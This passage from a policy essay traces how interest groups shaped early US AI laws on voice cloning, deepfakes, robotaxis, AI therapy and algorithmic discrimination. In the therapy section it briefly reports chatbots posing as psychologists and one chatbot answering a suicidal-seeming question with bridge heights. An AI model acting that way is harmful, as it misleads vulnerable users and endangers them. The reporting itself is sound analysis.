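The record companies found a better tool in the right of publicity, a body of state law that lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Tennessee's version followed a dispute over Elvis Presley, who died in 1977. A Memphis foundation gave donors pewter statuettes of Presley, and in 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that his right of publicity had ended with his death. In 1984 the legislature passed the Personal Rights Protection Act, which made a person's name, photograph and likeness property that heirs could inherit. *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, notes that the 1984 act did not explicitly protect voices.

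Governor Bill Lee proposed adding voices to Tennessee's likeness law on January 10, 2024, and signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act on March 21. The House had passed it 93 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0. Its backers included the RIAA, the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that record companies, entertainment unions and other arts groups had started a year earlier. Labels and performers often fight over contracts, but both wanted to stop strangers from cloning singers' voices. Nashville's music business was famous and well organised, while most companies that sold cloning software were small and based elsewhere.

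The Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act* (2024) defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person, whether it contains the real voice or a simulation. This covers a clone even if its maker copied no recording, which closes the gap that copyright left. The 1984 act dealt with advertising and fundraising, but the new one makes a person liable for publishing or performing a voice they know the owner did not authorise. Both the artist and a record company that has an exclusive contract with the artist can sue.

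The other new element lets a victim sue whoever supplied the software, as well as the person who used it. Loeb & Loeb's *Tennessee Leads the Charge in Codifying Legislation to Combat AI Misuse* (2024) quotes the clause, under which anyone who makes a technology available is liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission.

### Where the ban on tools came from

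The music industry was already familiar with bans on tools from the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 and from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the section on digital locks.

| Law or bill | What the tool does | Test for an illegal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tape law, 1992 | Gets around a copy control | Its "primary purpose or effect" |
| Section 1201, 1998 | Breaks a digital lock | "Primarily designed or produced" for it, or has little other commercial use, or its sellers market it for that use |
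| ELVIS Act, 2024 | Imitates a person without permission | Its "primary purpose or function" |
| NO FAKES bill, 2026 | Imitates an identified person without permission | "Primarily designed" for it, or has little other commercial use, or its sellers market it for that use |

Tennessee's wording is closer to the tape law than to section 1201, but many statutes refer to a primary purpose, so the resemblance does not prove borrowing. A much closer match is the No AI FRAUD Act, which Representatives María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced on the day Lee announced his proposal. It targeted any "personalized cloning service". Its definition of that term and Tennessee's clause share the list "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device", followed by the same phrase about primary purpose or function. The two texts almost certainly had a common source, and the RIAA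 supported both measures.

The evidence of copying from section 1201 is much stronger for the federal NO FAKES bill. The bill has the same three alternative tests in the same order, including the phrase "limited commercially significant purpose or use" and a provision on sellers who act "in concert" with somebody else.

Neither clause applies to most developers of general-purpose AI, because imitating voices is not the main purpose of a model that can do thousands of other things. The federal bill explicitly exempts a company that supplies a product from liability for the replicas its customers publish, unless the product itself fails one of the three tests. Computer makers obtained a similar exclusion from the tape law.

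The clauses may also miss many of the tools that worry people. In 2025 Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning services and found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had consented. Such services also sell narration for audiobooks and advertisements, so a court could easily find that unauthorised cloning is not their main purpose. Requiring services to verify consent would address this weakness more directly than banning tools based on their main purpose.

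### Other states, and the actors' union

New York restricted digital replicas of dead performers in 2020, before Tennessee acted. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of a real person's voice or likeness. Illinois added digital replicas to its publicity law in August 2024. California passed two laws the next month, one on dead performers and the other on contracts.

California's contract law came from SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, and it protects performers against their own employers. It voids certain terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a replica if the contract lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union representation. The same phrase appears in the agreement that ended the actors' strike in late 2023 and in the licensing rules of the NO FAKES bill.

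The record industry also influenced another part of the federal bill. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill draws on the ELVIS Act, including a provision for music labels that have contracts with recording artists. The federal proposal may also have influenced the ELVIS Act. Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis published their first draft of NO FAKES in October 2023, five months before Lee signed Tennessee's law, and largely the same groups supported both.

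### What the NO FAKES bill would do

The NO FAKES bill has had four versions since 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The latest, S. 4591, dates from May 20, 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote parts of it in June.

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give every individual, famous or not, a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. It must also show them in something they did not perform, or materially change the character of something they did perform. Authorised remixing, sampling and remastering do not count as replicas.

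A living person could license the right but not sell it, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A licence could last up to ten years and would have to be written, signed and describe the intended uses. A minor's licence would need court approval, could last at most five years, and would end when the minor turned 18. None of these limits would apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas.

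Despite the ten-year limit, a company could keep using a replica after its licence expired, as long as it had made the work under the licence and kept to its terms. A label with a licence from 2028 to 2038 could make an album with a singer's cloned voice in 2037 and still be selling it in 2060.

After a person's death, the heirs would hold the right for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. The committee added that a recording on sale counts as such use. If a singer's albums stayed on streaming services, the heirs would pass this test almost automatically and could renew the right twelve times without licensing any replicas.

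Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public would owe either a fixed sum or the victim's actual losses plus the profits from the replica, whichever was greater. The fixed sum would be $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for a company. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per work, so 150 plays of one cloned song would reach the limit. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

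Under the NO FAKES bill, platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid complaint, as they do for copyright under section 512. The bill goes further by requiring sites built around users' uploads to block later copies that match the removed replica's digital fingerprint. It also includes section 512's procedure for obtaining a user's identity by subpoena.

The bill exempts replicas in news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless they are sexually explicit. It also exempts libraries and nonprofit teaching. Someone whose replica happens to resemble a stranger would not be liable if the stranger has neither public recognition nor a commercially valuable voice.

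If Congress enacts the bill in this form, the federal right would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. The bill would preserve claims that existed on January 2, 2025, along with state laws on sexual or election-related replicas. Tennessee's act took effect in July 2024, and the Illinois and California laws on January 1, 2025, one day before the cutoff. These states would keep their rules, while states that waited would lose much of their power to write any. The bill would also preserve older state claims against suppliers of cloning tools, so a developer who passed the federal tests could still be sued under Tennessee's broader clause.

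### Stalled in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026 (Donaldson 2026). Roll Call notes that several members, including Ted Cruz of Texas, Mike Lee of Utah and Alex Padilla of California, still had doubts about its effect on speech.

By then, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026), the Trump administration had offered to support NO FAKES, a children's online safety bill and federal age checks if Congress would block state AI laws. The offer made a voice bill that the music industry wanted part of a negotiation over the states' power to regulate AI in general.

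No such package passed. On September 30 Blackburn, who had helped defeat a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz raised free speech concerns, including whether the bill might apply to AI images that President Trump shares or to satire from The Onion. Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and committee votes, and called it the "most baked" AI bill. The bill was still waiting for a floor vote in early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

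The contrast with Tennessee's 71 days fits Peltzman's account, in which an industry gets less when the other side is organised. In Washington the record companies had to satisfy YouTube and TikTok, which both came to support the bill. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists an exemption for libraries and archives and technical changes for streaming music services among the revisions. The committee then excluded characters that players customise inside video games from the rules on user uploads. These changes fit Litman's finding that, in copyright, groups that can send a lobbyist tend to get an exception.

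People who post videos had no lobbyist of that kind. The revised bill lets them contest a removal, but they would have to sign the objection by hand in front of a notary and swear to it under penalty of perjury. The platform could then choose to restore the video after at least 14 days. Section 512 requires no notary and gives sites more reason to put material back.

### Who the right protects

Supporters argue that the bill protects everyone, and ordinary people have suffered from cloned voices. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and left the school. Police concluded that the athletic director had made the recording with AI. NO FAKES would have let the principal demand the recording's removal and sue. The bill also has support well beyond the music industry.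 *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, names scammers and online predators as the bill's targets, and the anti-sexual-violence group RAINN and the American Medical Association have endorsed the bill.

The NO FAKES bill would reach only some fraud, because it covers replicas that someone makes available to the public, such as a fake advertisement in which an actor sells dental insurance. A criminal who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice makes nothing public, so the bill probably would not cover the call. It probably would not cover the video meeting in early 2024 at which imitations of senior colleagues persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million, either. Such frauds are already crimes, and the people who commit them are hard to find and rarely worth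 suing.

Civil liberties groups object mainly to the takedown system. Writing for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that platforms would have a financial incentive to remove lawful material.

The bill's text would give platforms much the same incentives as section 512 does. A platform that left up a satirical video of a governor after a complaint would risk $25,000 and the other side's legal fees. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a replica. That limit would not protect the platform here, because the video is plainly a replica and the dispute is over whether it counts as satire.

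Supporters can answer that false complaints would be expensive too. A person who files one without considering the exceptions in good faith would owe at least $25,000, a much stronger deterrent than any in the 1998 act. The penalty would probably discourage companies that send complaints in bulk. But the person whose video disappeared would still have to sue to collect, and few people would do that for one video.

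Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies the right of publicity, has warned that federal replica bills could help companies take control of performers' identities. A new singer with one offer from a label has little power to refuse an exclusive license to her voice. The bill partly addresses this by banning outright sale and setting a ten-year limit on licenses, which is better than a state law with no limit. But it imposes no liability for conduct covered by a contract signed before its enactment, so it would not help a performer whose old contract grants broad rights.

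The label's own right to sue can help or hurt a singer. Few singers can afford to pursue an anonymous uploader, and a label can do it for them. But a label could also sue over fan-made clones that the singer would rather ignore. In 2023 the musician Grimes invited anyone to make songs with a clone of her voice in return for half the royalties, and mentioned that she had no label. A singer who had licensed her voice exclusively to a label could not make that offer. Labels have more reason to want such licences now that they are making deals with the AI companies they sued. Warner's 2025 settlement with Suno, for instance, provides for AI songs that use the voices of artists who opt in.

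### A law that began with victims

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also deals with imitations of real people, but no industry asked for it. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn her photographs into nude images and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for about nine months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* records that Senator Cory Booker blocked Cruz's first attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. The House approved the final version 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

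| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Intimate images, real or AI-generated | Realistic replicas of any kind |
| Legal form | A crime, plus a duty on platforms | A property right |
| Who enforces it | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | The person, heirs, licensees and record labels |
| Removal after a complaint | Within 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
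| Can the poster object? | No formal procedure | Yes, with a notarised statement |
| Suppliers of tools | Not covered | Liable in some cases |

Both measures rely mainly on a duty on platforms to remove material after a complaint. That duty came from a bargain between copyright owners and internet companies, but legislators also used it for a 14-year-old. EFF opposed both measures as threats to lawful speech. The measure that began with victims is harsher on speakers in one respect, because it gives them no formal way to object.

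In other respects, the laws differ roughly as their sponsors did. Berry's family wanted the pictures removed and the person who made them punished, and did not need a right they could license or leave to heirs. Record companies and performers wanted control over a market as well as protection from fakes, and a property right gives them both. Calling the right property also helps them because Section 230 does not shield websites from intellectual property claims, and the text of the NO FAKES bill expressly classifies it as an intellectual property law. Currier (2026) quotes a Politico article on lawmakers' decision to use intellectual property law against deepfakes, including pornographic ones unrelated to the creative industries.

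The subject matter may explain the difference as well as the sponsors do, since nobody wants a lawful market in nude images of schoolgirls. The history of publicity law offers a fairer comparison, because the harms were similar. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertisements without her consent. Public anger led the legislature to make such commercial use a misdemeanour the next year and to let the victim sue. The law treated the wrong as an invasion of privacy, and the right ended when the person died. Tennessee's 1984 law, passed after a fight over a dead celebrity's image, addressed much the same conduct but created property that heirs could own.

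New York's law has worked reasonably well for AI. In July 2025 a federal judge let two voice actors proceed with claims under it against Lovo, a company they accuse of selling clones of their voices, but dismissed most of their copyright claims. The legislature had added voices to the statute in 1995, long before anyone could clone one cheaply. New York gave heirs such a right only in its 2020 law on dead performers, which the actors' union had lobbied for.

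## Laws that say who may do the job: self-driving cars and therapy

Some early AI statutes determine who may offer an automated service, whereas a property right in a voice does not determine who may sell AI music. Carmakers got such a law for driverless taxis in Michigan in 2016, and therapists got one for counselling in Illinois in 2025.

### Nevada, where the newcomer asked first

Google was testing self-driving cars in California by 2010, although no American statute expressly allowed them. In 2011 it hired David Goldwater, a Las Vegas lobbyist, to promote two measures in Nevada. One provided for licensing and testing self-driving cars, and the other would have let the person behind the wheel send text messages. Goldwater argued, according to a New York Times article, that the cars would be safer than human drivers, use less fuel and help the economy.

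Nevada passed Assembly Bill 511 that June, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011) called it the country's first driverless-car legislation. The bill defined a driverless car as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself, and left officials to write rules on safety, insurance and testing sites. Because the definition covered what the car could do, regardless of who built it, Google qualified on the same terms as Ford. The officials' rules required applicants for a testing licence to show 10,000 miles of automated driving, and Google had already driven 140,000.

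Google needed only permission, which a rule open to everyone gave it. Carmakers had more to gain from a rule about who could run the new service.

### Michigan's definition of a manufacturer

General Motors (GM) put $500 million into the ride-hailing company Lyft in January 2016 and bought Cruise, a self-driving start-up, two months later. Like Google and Uber, it planned to run driverless taxis. On August 31 a Michigan Senate committee met at Nexteer, a car-parts maker in Saginaw, to consider four bills on automated vehicles. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *SAVE Act Paves Way for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Michigan* (2016) records that GM, Ford and Nexteer testified in favour and that the bills left the committee without opposition. The full Senate passed them a week later.

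One of them, the SAVE Act (for Safe Autonomous Vehicle), dealt with fleets of driverless taxis. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016) reserves these projects for a "motor vehicle manufacturer". The manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the requirements, chooses the area they will serve and notifies the state transportation department. It can then begin without official approval. In return, it accepts liability for any incident in which the driving system is at fault.

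Technology companies had no way to qualify under the Senate's version, but they did under the final package. The law firm Dykema's *Michigan’s Governor Signs Historic Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2016) calls this the one important difference between the two. Governor Rick Snyder signed the bills in December. The definition in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* gives two ways to qualify.

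| Requirement | Established carmaker | Technology company |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Has made and distributed cars in the US that meet federal safety standards | Has made automated cars in the US that meet federal safety standards |
| Automated driving on public roads | None | At least 1,000,000 miles with a test driver |
| Proof of insurance in order to qualify | None | At least $10 million |

A carmaker with no automated driving experience could therefore start a driverless taxi service under the law, while a software company with 900,000 automated miles could not. This distinction is hard to justify on safety grounds, since the new risk came from the software, not the brakes or doors.

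The million-mile test suited Google, which had driven about two million automated miles by then. Uber had begun its first public trial in Pittsburgh only that September. Google, Uber, Lyft and four carmakers had helped shape the final bills. Uber nonetheless objected to the SAVE Act's "anti-tech protectionist elements" (Fortune, 2016), but added that a companion bill resolved many of them.

The restriction was also looser than it looked. Miller Canfield's *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the package did not expressly prohibit other companies from running automated taxis outside its terms. Such a company would arguably lose only the act's protection from local fees and regulation. The code also allows taxi networks for which a manufacturer only supplies the cars, so a software company could partner with a carmaker.

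### The same bill in other states

GM then asked legislators elsewhere for the Michigan law without the compromise. Lowy (2017), in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, found such bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee. GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey knew of at least ten states where the language was circulating, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*.

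Lightsey told Lowy that GM had not urged anyone to introduce the bills, but several legislators said its lobbyists had asked them to. One Maryland senator had hoped that GM would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore. The sponsors in Illinois and Tennessee had each received between $2,000 and $3,500 from the company, but these small sums are weak evidence. The legislators' accounts are much better evidence because they show the intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture.

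GM's public reason for supporting the bills was that one unsafe car could turn people against the technology. Ford, Volvo, Waymo (formerly Google's self-driving project), Uber and Lyft opposed the bills through a coalition, although Ford had testified for the Michigan package six months earlier. Audi feared that the text would exclude its partly automated cars, which still needed a driver ready to take over. In Arizona, the governor's staff and legislators met the companies together, and the chairman of the state Senate's transportation committee said that everyone except GM opposed the measure.

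By April 2017 Michigan was still the only state with a SAVE Act, according to Law360 (2017), which warned that such laws could shut out Nvidia, Bosch, Microsoft and Uber. Georgia passed a law on driverless cars that year but did not reserve them for carmakers. By November 2026 driverless taxis were common in Atlanta, Phoenix and San Francisco (WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race* (2026)).

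### What the clause did in Michigan

Michigan legislators kept the definition when they amended that section of the vehicle code in 2022, and it was still there in August 2025. Kast and Grainer's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026) reports that Waymo nevertheless began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in downtown Detroit in October 2026. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has announced a date for public rides there, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026).

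Detroit is years behind Phoenix, but the definition probably did not cause the delay. Waymo passed the million-mile mark before the law existed. Snow is a more likely obstacle, since WJR's car critic gives the city's four seasons as the reason to test there. The law may have kept start-ups with too few miles out of Michigan, but there would be no evidence of companies that never came.

The definition has also helped GM's rivals. Tesla makes and sells cars in the United States, so it meets the carmakers' test without showing any automated miles. Hyundai-owned Motional began offering driverless rides to Uber's customers in Las Vegas in December 2026 (Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). The same partnership would probably qualify in Michigan, because a carmaker could supply the fleet. GM itself stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December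 2024.

The clause probably outlasted its sponsor's interest in it because it constrained nobody powerful enough to get it repealed. Such survival can be a sign of path dependence, but that explanation is less likely here.

### Illinois reserves therapy for licence holders

In August 2025, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers had campaigned for. The act bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy delivered by online AI.

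It also limits how therapists may use AI. They may use it to schedule appointments, send bills, keep notes and look for trends in anonymised data. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts.

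The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so these limits do not bind psychiatrists. Read literally, the act also omits psychiatrists from the people who may offer therapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which already licenses therapists in Illinois, investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Its secretary, Mario Treto, said that people deserved care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs" (Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*).

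App makers have found it hard to tell what the act covers. Earkick, whose chatbot takes the form of a cartoon panda, at first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word so that the app would appear in searches, and later dropped therapy and medical terms again. The company told Newsday that the Illinois law was "very muddy", and it did not restrict access there. If a company can comply just by changing how it describes its app, the law protects people only from false labels, and the app can still give them bad advice.

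### Safety and access

Supporters of these laws could point to real harms. Early in 2025 the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against chatbots that posed as therapists. It cited lawsuits over two teenagers who had used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, some of which claimed to be psychologists. One of the teenagers, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide. Stanford researchers tested several therapy chatbots by telling them that the user had lost a job and asking which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. One chatbot answered with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

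Critics reply that many people have no therapist for a chatbot to replace. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government considers short of mental health professionals. In March 2025 a Dartmouth team published a trial of 210 adults, about half of whom used its chatbot, Therabot, for several weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. The users' depression symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than the waiting group's. But the researchers monitored the conversations and were ready to intervene, and they did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

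The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 903* (2026), which analyses a bill modelled on the Illinois act, describes chatbots as cheap, easy to reach and less embarrassing to confide in. It cites an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were more willing to disclose personal matters. It also notes that chatbots have no clinical training and no duty to report a danger or keep a confidence.

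Neither body of evidence shows that a licensing rule works better than a plainer one. The worst cases involved companion characters and general-purpose chatbots, most of which do not advertise therapy, so the Illinois act barely applies to them. Therabot, which its makers designed and tested as a treatment, is much closer to what the act prohibits.

### Where the Illinois act spread

In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) counted Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada as of November 2026. The seven laws differ a good deal. Moen (2026) compares the statutes' terms in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, which was written for the maker of a mental-health app. Four of the statutes Moen covers, including Utah's permissive law, show the range.

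| State and start date | Rule | Enforcement | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots may operate if they disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users tell them | Consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or program it to provide mental health care | Public health division | Up to $15,000 |
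| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licence holders may offer therapy | Professional licensing department | Up to $10,000 |
| Tennessee, July 2026 | Companies may not present AI as a qualified mental health professional | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits | $5,000 |

Rhode Island's law is the clearest copy of Illinois's, with text that Moen calls almost identical. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes the same restrictions on licensed therapists. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Vermont exempts approved research studies (DHInsights, 2026), which could allow another Therabot trial.

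California's bill, *SB 903*, took its unusual title from the Illinois act (California Legislature). Its sponsors included the state's associations of family therapists and psychologists and a health workers' union. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said that AI "cannot be the professional itself" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). The boards that license psychologists and nurses also supported it, so two likely enforcers sided with the professions they regulate. Hospitals, doctors, technology companies and telehealth firms opposed the bill, arguing mainly that it would stop clinicians from using helpful tools.

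By May 2026 the Senate had amended SB 903 to let AI talk to clients if it met federal guidance for low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The final bill passed 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30 (LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026)). Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he signed a separate bill, AB 1979, that preserves clinicians' professional judgement.

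### Chatbots that belong to no profession

Legislators took a different approach to chatbots in general. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that most built on laws New York and California passed in 2025. Every law reviewed in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) requires reminders that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. New York requires the reminder every three hours for all users, while California requires it that often only for minors.

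States have also copied chatbot laws from each other, but not from Illinois. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's. New York enacted its law in May 2025, three months before Illinois acted, so the disclosure model was already available. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws may have helped that model spread, since it spared rules on child safety.

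The Illinois wording would also have been hard to extend to general-purpose chatbots. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy", but only in a clinical or professional setting. Without that limit, a general-purpose chatbot would break the law whenever it consoled someone. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could cover a general-purpose system whatever its maker calls it. Many other states exempt virtual assistants and other systems whose main purpose is not companionship.

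Colorado and Rhode Island have adopted both kinds of law. A company there may have to keep its chatbot from offering therapy and also make sure it responds properly when a user mentions suicide. This is another case of layering, with no sign that the licensing approach prevented the other kind of law.

### A mileage test and a licensing department

Driving requires a licence too, but Michigan treated the automated system as the driver whenever it is switched on. Illinois could have set a standard that a chatbot might pass, but it reserved the job of therapist for people. The difference reflects who asked for each law. Fortune's list of the companies that shaped Michigan's bills includes no drivers' group, and the carmakers stood to gain from automated driving, while the social workers in Illinois stood to lose work to chatbots.

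The two definitions also left excluded companies with different options. Google could negotiate a mileage requirement that it had already met. Software cannot qualify as a licensed individual however well it performs in tests, so an app maker in Illinois must hire licensed therapists, change what it claims to offer or persuade the legislature to amend the act. The exception in Vermont and the amendments in California suggest that legislators will allow some products, though small app makers have much less influence than Google had.

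Enforcement probably matters more in the long run. Michigan's transportation department receives a notice from each manufacturer and has no reason to care whether Google is on the list. Licence holders in Illinois can complain to the state's department about unlicensed rivals, and its investigators already handle such complaints. Stigler regarded occupational licensing as a standard way for a trade to control who enters it, and AI therapy laws extend that control to machines without creating a new agency.

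Associations in other licensed professions could ask for similar laws. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) notes that people now also rely on AI for tax preparation, legal services and financial advice, much of which licensed professionals have traditionally provided. Each law would cover one of the many jobs that a single general-purpose model can do.

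## Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and replaced in 2026

Unlike Illinois's rule for one profession, Colorado's 2024 act covered software used in many trades to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. No state had passed so broad an AI law before. Legislators replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before companies were due to start complying. This quick replacement is the strongest evidence that an early AI law need not bind later legislators.

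### What the act required

State Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill in April 2024. It mirrored a Connecticut bill, according to *2024 Session of the Colorado General Assembly*, a summary by the law firm Hall & Evans. States were meant to pass the same law while Congress delayed, and Rodriguez said that the bill "isn't trying to change the world right now" (News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations* (2024)).

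The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) treated an AI system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in one. It defined these as decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The phrase closely resembles the wording of the European data regulation's rule on automated decisions, which goes back to the French law of 1978. It probably came into the bill through Colorado's 2021 privacy act, which uses nearly the same words.

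Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, disability, age or another protected trait. If a company had followed the act's detailed requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

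Under the 2024 act, a rental company with 200 employees that bought software to score prospective tenants would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. The assessment would have been a written analysis of what the system does, whether it might discriminate and what the company has done about it. The software's developer would have had to describe the training data, the known limits and the tests for bias. The rental company would have had to tell applicants about the software before deciding. Rejected applicants could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong data and, where feasible, appealed to a person. If the company found discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the programme and the assessment on certain conditions.

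### How the exemptions got in

As introduced, *Senate Bill 24-205* had no exemption for insurers or banks, only one for AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to document training and testing, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, much as the European Union was about to require.

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, shared Rodriguez's concern about civil rights but urged senators to oppose the bill. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce also urged them to oppose it, on behalf of more than 1,000 businesses, in *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The committee's April 24 rewrite, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), kept the chapter on general-purpose models and still made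 no concessions to insurers or banks.

On May 2, Rodriguez offered a floor amendment that removed the chapter on general-purpose models (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003*, 2024). It also added clauses under which an insurer or bank would count as complying with the act if its own regulator already held it to rules at least as strict.

Insurers soon won easier terms. Two days later, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the Colorado Bankers Association and the Colorado Hospital Association asked a House committee for amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) shows that the committee adopted one for insurers the same evening, without objection. The amendment, published as the General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), dropped the test of strictness. An insurer now complied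 by being subject to a 2021 Colorado law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside data, and to any rules under it. The same applied to developers of the AI that insurers used. Hall & Evans note that the state's insurance division was still writing rules for life, car and health insurance. Read literally, the amendment let an insurer in another line of business comply with the AI act before the division had written any rules for it. Banks remained under the stricter clause of May 2.

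The committee adopted the insurers' amendment about half an hour after their witness's panel began. Someone must have drafted it beforehand, so it did not result from the testimony. The hearing record does not identify the drafter. This evidence shows that insurers wanted a change and benefited from one, which falls short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss require. Insurers also had a fair argument, since a separate law already covered their use of algorithms. Developers of general-purpose models gained even more in those few days, but there is less evidence about who asked for their chapter to be removed.

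### Two years of second thoughts

The Senate had passed the bill 23 to 11, and the House passed it 41 to 22 on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17. In a letter quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Polis described Colorado as "among the first in the country" to attempt regulation on such a scale, but he did not mean this as praise. The National Law Review reports that he signed with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the act before its duties began in February 2026.

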